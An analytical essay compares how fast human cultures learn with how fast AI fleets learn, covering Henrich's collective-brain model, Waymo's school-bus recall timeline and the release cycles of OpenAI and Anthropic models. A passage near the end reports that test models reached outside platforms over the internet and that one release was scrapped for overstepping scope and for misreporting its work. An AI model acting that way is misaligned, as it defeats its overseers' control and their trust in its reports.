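Culture, in the sense that researchers on cultural evolution use, is whatever people learn from one another, including tools, customs and beliefs. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in human-made objects with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. The objects came mostly from North American archaeology, and the measurements included the width of stone arrowheads, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the length of houses. He expressed every rate in darwins:

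rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end of a period, and Δt is its length in millions of years. The objects changed faster on average, at 4,709 darwins against 3,187 for the animals. But measured rates for both are higher over short periods, because many changes reverse and cancel out over long ones. Perreault therefore fitted a line relating rate to period length for each group, and compared the groups over equal periods.

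| Period | Typical change in animals | Typical change in objects |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Culture thus changes about one and a half times as fast as biology over a year and nearly six times as fast over a millennium. It also changes faster when Perreault measures change per generation, even over periods shorter than one human generation. He assumes a human generation of 20 years, though 25 to 30 is more usual. Genes pass only from parents to children, but people can copy anyone alive, and they can improve a tool on purpose before passing it on.

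These rates measure change, not improvement. A narrower pipe stem isn't necessarily better, and Japanese swordsmiths who followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years may just have had a good method. The sample also leaves out some of the fastest changes, because archaeologists often can't tell whether a people changed its tools quickly or newcomers replaced it. The speed of cultural change varies greatly with what is spreading. *Schrödinger's What is Life* (2023) contrasts farming, which took thousands of years to spread, with new electronic gadgets, which take months.

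### The collective brain

Culture is cumulative when skills build up over generations until nobody could reinvent them alone in one lifetime. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain in which each person acts as a neuron. They attribute inventions to lucky accidents, new combinations of old ideas and small improvements, more than to individual genius. At least 22 people had made electric light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some touched a hot stove, but he saw the accident's value because he already knew the rubber industry's problems.

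Joseph Henrich had earlier built a mathematical model of how a population keeps or loses a difficult skill, which he published in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). It works in three steps:

1. Every learner copies the most skilled member of the previous generation.
2. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up worse than their teacher. The typical shortfall is α, and the spread of results around it is β.
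3. A few learners do better than the teacher, through luck or talent. The next generation copies the best of them.

With N learners, and a bell-like curve with a long upper tail for their results, the best skill changes in each generation by:

change = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

The skill holds steady when the population N equals e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is the shortfall and β is the spread. That is about 615 people if the shortfall is seven times the spread, and about 1,670 if it is eight times. In a smaller population the skill decays, even though every individual is as clever as before. Because the change in skill depends on the logarithm of N, doubling the population adds only 0.69β per generation. Better teaching, which lowers α, can easily add more.

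Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets and several kinds of spear over about 8,000 years, after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the result depends on the first step. In simulations, the link between population and skill disappears if learners copy the most common behaviour or only their own parents. Field studies suggest that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues add that people who lose their best teachers can practise more, or can accept a catch of 90 fish a day instead of 100. The result also depends on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative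 Culture*, defined a tool's complexity by how much its parts depend on one another, and found that population then mattered much less.

The Tasmanian case is in dispute. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review that found Tasmanians kept making stone tools, clothes and canoes after they gave up simple bone tools.

### Evidence from islands and experiments

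Islands allow a better test because the sea makes it easier to tell who belongs to a population. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the fishing tools that ten Pacific island groups used at the time of early contact with Europeans. They scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prising clams off a reef has one part and a baited crab trap has 16, according to Matt Ridley's newspaper column *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*.

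Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had several times as many kinds of fishing tool as Malekula, with 1,100, and its tools were about twice as complex. Hawaii had 250 times as many people, so the returns to population size diminished steeply. Contact with other islands also mattered. Yap, which traded widely, had 43 tools averaging five parts each, while remote Santa Cruz, with almost as many people, had 24 tools averaging four parts.

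Ten island groups are a small sample, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) disputes that these data support Henrich's model. A later study of 40 societies that grew or herded their food, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in their total number of parts. Results for hunter-gatherers are mixed, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) describes the whole hypothesis as highly debated. Better tools may also lead to larger populations, because better fishing tools can feed more people. Muthukrishna and Henrich include that effect in their own account of how brains and cultures evolved.

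Laboratory experiments can rule out that explanation by assigning people to groups. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then drew his own version, which the game scored by how much food it would catch. After each of the 15 rounds, players saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most began with worse tools than the video's, but the final tools in groups of 8 and 16 were as good or better, and those two sizes did about equally well.

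Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Since the answer depends so much on the analysis, this experiment is weak evidence for either side. In a different experiment, reported in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi found that larger groups did better at jigsaw puzzles. Muthukrishna and colleagues had people pass on skills such as tying complicated knots through a chain of learners. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022), the chains made much more progress when each newcomer could study five predecessors instead of one.

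In the paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person saw one earlier design, but not when each saw two or four. The researchers suspect that the extra designs overloaded people's memories, so they copied less selectively.

Seeing more examples therefore seems to help when a task is hard enough to need them and learners can tell which ones to copy. A training run can include far more examples than a person can hold in mind. But a developer still has to pick the useful sessions out of millions, usually without the clear scores that Derex's players received.

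### Which human timescale fits a fleet

A generation is the time a population takes to replace its members. It is a poor measure of how quickly a lesson spreads, because adults copy one another within days. A mechanic who finds a quicker way to free a seized bolt can show it to the whole workshop the same afternoon, or to strangers in a video that evening. Even Henrich's model doesn't need children, since the same process would run once a year if adults copied their best colleague once a year. If each quarterly release counted as a generation, a fleet would go through 100 generations in 25 years, but people go through thousands of rounds of copying in that time. Only things that people learn young and seldom revise, such as a first language, change at the pace of generations.

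The four measures of a fleet's learning each have a better human counterpart:

| Quantity | Human counterpart | Rough human figure |
|---|---|---|
| Update delay | A profession that changes its official practice | 8 to 13 years from publication to guideline in British medicine |
| Throughput | Everyone in contact with one another | Rises with population and contact, with diminishing returns |
| Sample efficiency | One person learning one skill | A few dozen throws to adjust to prism goggles |
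| Sequential rounds | One person at work, or a series of clinical trials | Nearly 100 a day at work; one every five or six years for trials |

A fleet with the average delay of 75 days from the earlier example would learn about 40 to 60 times faster than British medicine. This comparison makes the fleet look better than it should, because a guideline normally rests on controlled trials, while a weight update may rest only on users' ratings. The same fleet is very slow compared with a person who corrects a mistake at the next attempt. Medicine is the fairer comparison for a lesson that every user will receive, but an individual is fairer when the lesson matters only to the person who taught it.

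### What relearning costs, and what it gives

Each person has to spend time learning, however quickly people copy one another. Teaching a two-hour procedure to a million nurses takes two million hours, or about 1,000 working years. If nurses work for 40 years, 25,000 of them leave every year. Training their replacements for 5,000 hours each takes 125 million hours a year just to maintain the existing workforce. An AI developer, by contrast, pays once to train a lesson into a model's weights and can then copy the file to every machine at almost no cost.

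The saving is smaller when the developer builds a new model from scratch, because the new model doesn't start from the old weights. It has to relearn everything from stored data, though only once for the whole fleet.

In Henrich's formula, copying a file makes the shortfall α zero. Although a fleet needs many copies to gather experience, two would preserve a skill as safely as two million. But copying also makes the spread β zero. In a human population, some learners misunderstand the teacher and happen on something better, which the next generation copies. Copying a file never produces such lucky mistakes, so all of a fleet's improvement has to come from training.

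People also come to a problem with different teachers, trades and working conditions, so a thousand of them will try many approaches. Copies of a model vary too, because chance and context affect their answers, but they share habits and blind spots, so a thousand sessions amount to fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

Variety can suffer when everyone learns from everyone else. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple programs invent virtual objects together, and found that large populations with only partial contact between their groups produced the most complex objects. In a computer model in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019), more connections made people better at each skill but left the population with fewer kinds of skill. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from having too much contact.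 They also report that, across 68 countries, those whose people differ more in values and beliefs tend to be more innovative, although this correlation does not prove that the differences cause the innovation.

Diversity can also limit the damage from a bad lesson. When doctors in different countries follow different customs, comparing results between countries can reveal that a treatment used in one of those countries is harmful. If every copy of a model changes on the same day, the developer has no such comparison unless it keeps some copies on the old version.

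A developer can deliberately train a varied set of agents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's league. But separately trained agents can't share what they learn by averaging their weight changes, as identical copies can. Instead, the developer has to train one model on records of the others' play, which is closer to how people learn from one another.

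## Driving fleets: Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the same driving software in all cars of one generation, so they have the same skills and make the same mistakes. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had misjudged where the pickup would go. Waymo sent out a correction between 20 December and 12 January, so every car had it within 32 days of the collisions.

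### From one odd event to every car

Waymo and Tesla, which sells cars that drive themselves under a person's supervision, both improve their software in a loop:

1. The cars record events that may hold a lesson, such as hard braking, a near miss or a supervising driver grabbing the wheel. They produce too much video to upload all of it, so software on board picks what to send.
2. Engineers look for similar events in the recordings and label what the software should have recognised or done.
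3. They retrain the neural networks on the new examples and change hand-written rules where necessary.
4. They test the new version in simulation, often by replaying a recorded event with changes, such as a faster cyclist. Then they test it on roads.
5. They send it to a few cars, watch for problems, and send it to the rest.

In 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how Tesla's network had been detecting a bicycle on a rack behind a car as a separate object. Engineers collected more pictures of bicycles on cars from the fleet, labelled each car and its bicycle as one vehicle, and retrained the network. Two years later, he described a larger project, in which Tesla taught its cars to judge distance and speed without radar. The engineers wrote 221 triggers for recording useful scenes, gathered about a million short videos, and went through seven rounds of testing in "shadow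 mode", in which a new network makes predictions in customers' cars but does not control them.

Shadow mode gives a fleet more successive rounds of correction than releases, because engineers can find and fix several sets of mistakes before a new version drives anyone. But it can't show how other road users would have reacted to the new version's choices.

### Miles, releases and rare events

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to figures from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, the total would have passed 230 million by November 2026. By Tesla's own count, its customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving system by late 2025, though a person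 was responsible for the car throughout. In 2021, when Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, it reported more than 20 billion miles in simulation.

Neither company publishes a fixed release schedule. Tesla released version 13 of its system in late 2024 and version 14 in October 2025, with smaller updates in between. Waymo issued one release on 20 August 2025 and an urgent correction on 5 November, 77 days later.

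Pooling helps most with rare events. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million miles. An American who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 800 years. Waymo's fleet would meet it every five weeks, and a fleet that drove a billion miles a year, about twice a week. If the software needed 50 examples, Waymo would take nearly five years to collect them on the road. Simulation can shorten that wait by turning one recording into thousands of variations, if the simulated cars and pedestrians behave realistically.

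More miles have not automatically produced a better driver. Tesla has far more supervised miles than Waymo, but Waymo was first to run a large driverless service. In May 2026, Waymo had 577 robotaxis registered in Texas and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The comparison can't isolate the effect of data, because the companies have different business plans and equip their cars differently. Waymo's cars carry laser sensors and radar and rely on detailed maps, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras.

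### The learner driver

Patel writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier life count as training. He does not show the calculation, but we can make a rough version. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. The table converts miles to hours at an assumed average of 25 miles an hour.

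| Experience | Miles | Hours | Multiple of 93,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on public roads, around the time it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 | 20 million | 0.8 million | 9 |
| Waymo, to July 2025 | 100 million | 4 million | 43 |
| Tesla with supervision, to late 2025 | 6 billion | 240 million | 2,600 |
| Waymo in simulation, to 2021 | 20 billion | 800 million | 8,600 |

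Tesla's miles and Waymo's simulated miles fall within Patel's range, but Waymo's road miles fall far short of it. Tesla's figure overstates its training data, since the cars upload only a small part of the data they collect. Both companies also kept adding miles after their systems could already drive.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether simulated miles count. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, would count them. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had learned the rules from only 100 games with an outside simulator and played the rest "in its head", he would still care about the 40 million. People also rehearse in their heads, but Byrnes notes that they mostly stop attending to their surroundings while doing so. On that view, the 93,000 hours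 already include a person's mental practice.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with Waymo's whole training history, because the teenager has already learned from years of other experience. But he argues that no known general learning algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then practise in real cars for 30 hours and drive as well as a person. He reasons that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

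The essayist Byrnes was answering disagrees with him about how much is missing. He gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing program, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's in-car computer. That would be a good reason why nobody has built it, so the fact that nobody has is weaker evidence for Byrnes's view. But two years at eight hours a day is nearly 6,000 hours, about 300 times the teenager's practice, so even if the essayist is right, the program would be much less sample-efficient than the teenager.

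The handicap looks smaller once we count the time it takes to train every new person, as in the earlier example of nurses. If three million Americans learn to drive each year and each practices for 20 hours, together they practice for 60 million hours a year, which is 15 times the total hours Waymo's cars had driven by July 2025.

### School buses: how long one lesson took

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. New drivers learn this rule from a page in a handbook. In the school year that began in August 2025, Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly in Austin and Atlanta.

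An update caused at least some of the violations, as Waymo explained to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The update, which was released on 20 August and reached most of the fleet by mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and Waymo's tests did not catch the problem before release.

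Some violations came earlier. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (FOX 7 Austin) reports that Austin's bus cameras recorded 19 between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Waymo connects only 12 citations to the August release, the first on 25 September. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations therefore have no published explanation.

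The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then went past it. The company's own monitoring detected it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release.

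| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First event traced to the fault, 22 September | First cars corrected, 5 November | 44 |
| First event traced to the fault, 22 September | Last cars corrected, 17 November | 56 |
| Decision to send the correction, 30 October | Last cars corrected, 17 November | 18 |

The update delay for this fault was therefore 44 to 56 days, counting from the first known event. Waymo took 38 of those days to decide to send a correction. A shorter release cycle would have saved little time, because Waymo bypassed its normal schedule. It is unclear from the filing whether the correction changed neural network weights, hand-written rules or both. In any case, engineers had to work out what had gone wrong, so the delay measures how fast both the company and its cars learned.

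Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after the last car received the fix. A recall for a software fault like this one is a legal step that doesn't require cars to return to a garage, so its date doesn't measure how fast the fleet learned.

### Whether the lesson held

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, the school district's lawyers complained that violations were averaging 1.5 a week and that five had occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the software correction failed. The last of the 19 violations on video occurred on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the correction, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

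Later violations are harder to explain away. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* reports that on 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. Federal investigators list another on 14 January. That makes six in a little over eight weeks, or about one per school week excluding holidays, which is a lower rate than before.

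The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote human assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Teaching the software to keep waiting for a bus would not prevent this violation if a remote assistant could still overrule the software.

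An assistant chief of Austin's police compared the fleet unfavourably with human drivers, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. That does not show that they learned from the first. The district had issued about 7,000 citations in a city of several hundred thousand drivers, so only one or two drivers in a hundred received any, and most of those would have avoided a second by chance even if the first taught them nothing. Waymo's 24 citations were spread over many cars, and judging which group drove better would require knowing how often each met a stopped bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had already claimed to outperform human drivers around school buses after the November update.

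A large fleet can in principle check a correction quickly. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means only 2,000 a week, the 12 citations connected to the fault came from about 14,000 encounters over seven weeks, or about one in 1,200. To be 95% confident that failures have become rarer than that, a company needs about 3,600 encounters (three times 1,200) in a row without a failure. Waymo's fleet would reach that number in under two weeks. A person who met one stopped bus on each of 180 school days a year would need 20 years.

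The check works only if the company notices its failures, and a car that fails to recognise a bus's signals will not record a violation. Austin's school district could count the violations because all its buses carry cameras, staff at an outside firm review the footage, and the district's police decide what counts as an offence. Waymo later worked with the district to collect data on bus lights under different conditions, which gave Waymo's engineers examples to label.

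Violations continued into the spring. Federal investigators looked into one on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026). In November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports.

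NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing. A majority after the fix is consistent with very different changes in the daily rate of incidents, depending on when the later ones happened. Waymo finished installing the fix 90 days into the school year, and the inquiry opened 354 days later, on 6 November 2026. If incidents continued throughout those 354 days, most could have come after the fix even if the daily rate had dropped by up to three-quarters. If they stopped in late March, about 128 days after the fix, the rate over those 128 days can have dropped by no more than about 30%. Both estimates ignore school holidays, growth in the fleet and any incidents before August.

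If Waymo's statement about citations is complete, it would be good evidence of learning. At the district's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between late March and early November. But keeping cars away from buses would also reduce citations, and many districts have no cameras to record violations.

How fast the fleet learned therefore depends on how broadly one defines the lesson. Waymo corrected one fault in eight weeks, and no published evidence shows that it came back. The broader lesson, to stay stopped for school buses whatever might prompt a car to move, took at least ten months, from the first violation in Atlanta in May 2025 to the last dated one in March 2026. The correction was general and reached every car at once, but it covered only one of several ways to make the same mistake.

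### What crash rates can show

Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. According to NPR, independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo divides the number of crashes its driverless cars have had by the miles they have driven. It then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, using police records and an allowance for unreported minor crashes.

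Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles up to January of that year. It also found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. The study was observational and did not randomly assign trips to Waymos or human drivers. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers and old cars, so Waymo could beat the human average without matching a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an average fleet with Waymo's mileage would have been involved in only about one death by July 2025.

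Some of the difference comes from equipment rather than learning. A Waymo's sensors cover every direction at once, and it doesn't get tired. In January 2026, one struck a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, as Blad reports. A person with the same sensors and reaction time might also have done better than the driver in the model.

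Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would measure how skilled the fleet has become, not how fast it learned. A company could reach a 92% reduction after two years or after twenty. Comparing cumulative totals published at two dates would not easily reveal progress either, because each total combines recent miles with those driven by older software. To measure learning speed, Waymo would have to publish crash rates for each release separately, on similar roads, with enough miles per release to tell improvement from luck. If serious crashes happen once in several million miles, a release that stays in use for ten weeks at 2 million miles a week would have only a handful, which makes that distinction difficult.

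Measuring mistakes that happen more often than crashes would give an answer sooner. The August release made Waymo's cars worse at stopping for school buses, but the fault caused no collisions, so it didn't show up in the crash statistics.

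## Frontier assistants: what a new version every few weeks has learned

Release dates are easier to find for chat assistants than for cars. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, announce each new model by name, so anyone can measure their retraining cycles. But neither company publishes how much of a new version's skill came from the fleet's own experience.

### Ten weeks between flagships

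The first table lists OpenAI's most capable general models from August 2025 to November 2026. It leaves out smaller and specialised models, so it has no entry for GPT-5.3.

| OpenAI flagship | Released | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
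| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

Anthropic has had two lines of leading models since June 2026, when it added the more expensive Fable to its existing Opus line.

| Anthropic model | Released | Days since the previous one in its line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
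| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between April and June 2026 | At most 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | 98 since Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

OpenAI's flagships arrived 67 days apart on average, and Anthropic's Opus models 69 days apart. "Quarterly" was a fair description in the autumn of 2025, when users waited 97 days for one company's next flagship and 111 for the other's, but each line now gets new weights about every ten weeks, or five to six times a year. In the bandit problem described earlier, going from four batches to five or six lowers the upper bound on regret from about 140 times the level for constant updating to between 27 and 52 times, so even this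 modest change in pace could matter.

Flagship release dates also leave out many updates. OpenAI lists two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It lists a version of GPT-6 for ordinary chat on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August without changing their version numbers. Counting that update, Sol changed four times in the 131 days between 9 July and 17 November.

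Not every extra release is an extra round of learning. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by European Union law, gives 6 August as the latest date on which training data was collected, 28 days before the model's release. If GPT-6.1 Sol needed a similar gap, it could not have learned from people using GPT-6 Sol, which had come out only seven days earlier.

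With T at 67 days and L at the same 28 days, the update delay is T/2 + L, so the average experience waits about 62 days before it can affect a flagship. This is a best case, because the newest data may have come from hired experts and the newest conversations may have been older. Anthropic appears to be about as quick. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that some data was collected in July 2026, at most 22 days before release.

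Knowledge of the world lags much further behind. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of 18 May for GPT-6.2 Astra, so its training data contain little about later events. It was already six months out of date when OpenAI released it. OpenAI's web crawl for the original GPT-6 Astra also ended in about May. This suggests that OpenAI kept the pretrained model and reran only the later stages of training. A new version would then learn recent lessons about how to work, but its knowledge of the news would stay the same.

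### Old weights stay in use

Assistant makers run many versions side by side, so an update does not reach every copy at once. Fleet arguments often assume that it does, and Waymo came close to this with its cars. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 for software developers on 11 December 2026, 491 days after its release. Anthropic is retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. Businesses often want a model that behaves the same from month to month, so some copies run for more than a year without learning anything.

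Which version people use also depends on whether they pay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to paying users of its work and coding products, but not for ordinary chat. A chat version followed, dated 23 November. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that paying subscribers got it first, with no date for free users. In October, by contrast, OpenAI had made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running a better model for a billion people can be expensive, so most users may wait months to benefit from what a new model has learned.

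### Releases that companies held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is missing from the first table because OpenAI scrapped its planned October release. In late September, the company announced that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. An October release would have given Astra's users new weights within 58 days of the previous version, but they waited 75 days for GPT-6.2.

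OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems after test versions of its models reached outside platforms over the internet. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that a model must now pass through: research on sealed-off computers, use by employees, and release to outsiders. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review first. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

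The US government caused two shorter delays. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reports that, under a voluntary arrangement with the White House, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-vetted partners on 26 June and released it generally 13 days later. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both until 1 July.

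All these delays lengthen L, the time for training and testing, and a developer cannot recover that time by collecting data more often. They are also evidence against the assumption that testing will keep pace with new versions. Testing of GPT-6.1 Astra caught a problem before release, as it should, but the developer missed a round as a result.

### Which conversations can become lessons

OpenAI may train on individual users' conversations in products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, unless they opt out. The data can include text, images, audio and video. Anthropic trains only on text, and uses chats and coding sessions if the user has agreed or has sent feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Both companies' standard terms exclude, by default, data from business customers and from developers who call the models from their own programs through an application programming interface (API).

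TecAdmin notes that developers can use Gemini 4 Hydrogen, one of Google's cheaper models, for free through its API, but that in exchange Google uses their data to improve its products.

The default exclusions remove a particularly valuable kind of experience, because businesses often find out whether an answer was right, such as when a customer accepts a contract or a program passes its tests. A person chatting at home may close the window without indicating whether the answer was right. Codex sessions help fill this gap for programming, since individuals use Codex for real projects and the record can include test results. For much other professional work, the AI developer may never see the outcome.

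The two companies' European disclosures differ on whether a model was trained on interactions with itself, which matters for learning speed. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with its other products, but not with Astra. Whatever Astra learned from use therefore came from people using other models, mostly its predecessors. Anthropic states that it trained Opus 5 on interactions with both Opus 5 and its other products, and that the data may include employees' use of versions it never releases. A model can therefore begin learning from its own mistakes before its public release, though only from those that employees run into.

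Neither disclosure gives the share of training data that comes from users. Both companies tick the highest box on the form, for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, don't help either. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI groups information from "our users or human trainers and researchers" into a single category, which would include both a volunteer's chat about a recipe and a lawyer's paid example of a merger document. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* uses the same grouping.

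### Where the improvements come from

New versions usually score higher than old ones, but a higher score does not show that users taught the model anything. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test built from professional tasks, while writing 22% fewer tokens. Bloomberg reports that, according to OpenAI, the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets also follow instructions and industry standards more closely.

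Training data made for the purpose is an obvious source of that kind of gain, other than users. OpenAI says in its European disclosure, which covers the model's first and later releases, that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real office work. This fits Patel's account of specialists who write examples of polished Word files. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes reinforcement learning as another way of making data, in which the developer uses computation to find good attempts for the model to copy. He says companies that supply expert examples and practice tasks already earn billions of dollars a year, and he expects tens of billions soon.

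Older models also supply training data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of Astra's training material. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes OpenAI's growing use of such synthetic data, including practice prompts and examples in several languages. Anthropic also lists synthetic data among the sources for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Synthetic data matter even more because OpenAI did not build Astra by adjusting an earlier model's weights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) says the same of GPT-5.5. A lesson GPT-5.5 learned from its users could therefore reach Astra only if somebody had kept the relevant conversations or if the synthetic examples GPT-5.5 wrote happened to show it.

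Improvements also spread between models of different sizes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* explains that similar training methods brought Astra's advances to these cheaper models. Astra's users can have contributed little or nothing in 19 days. Sol and Luna improved because OpenAI's researchers had found a better way to train.

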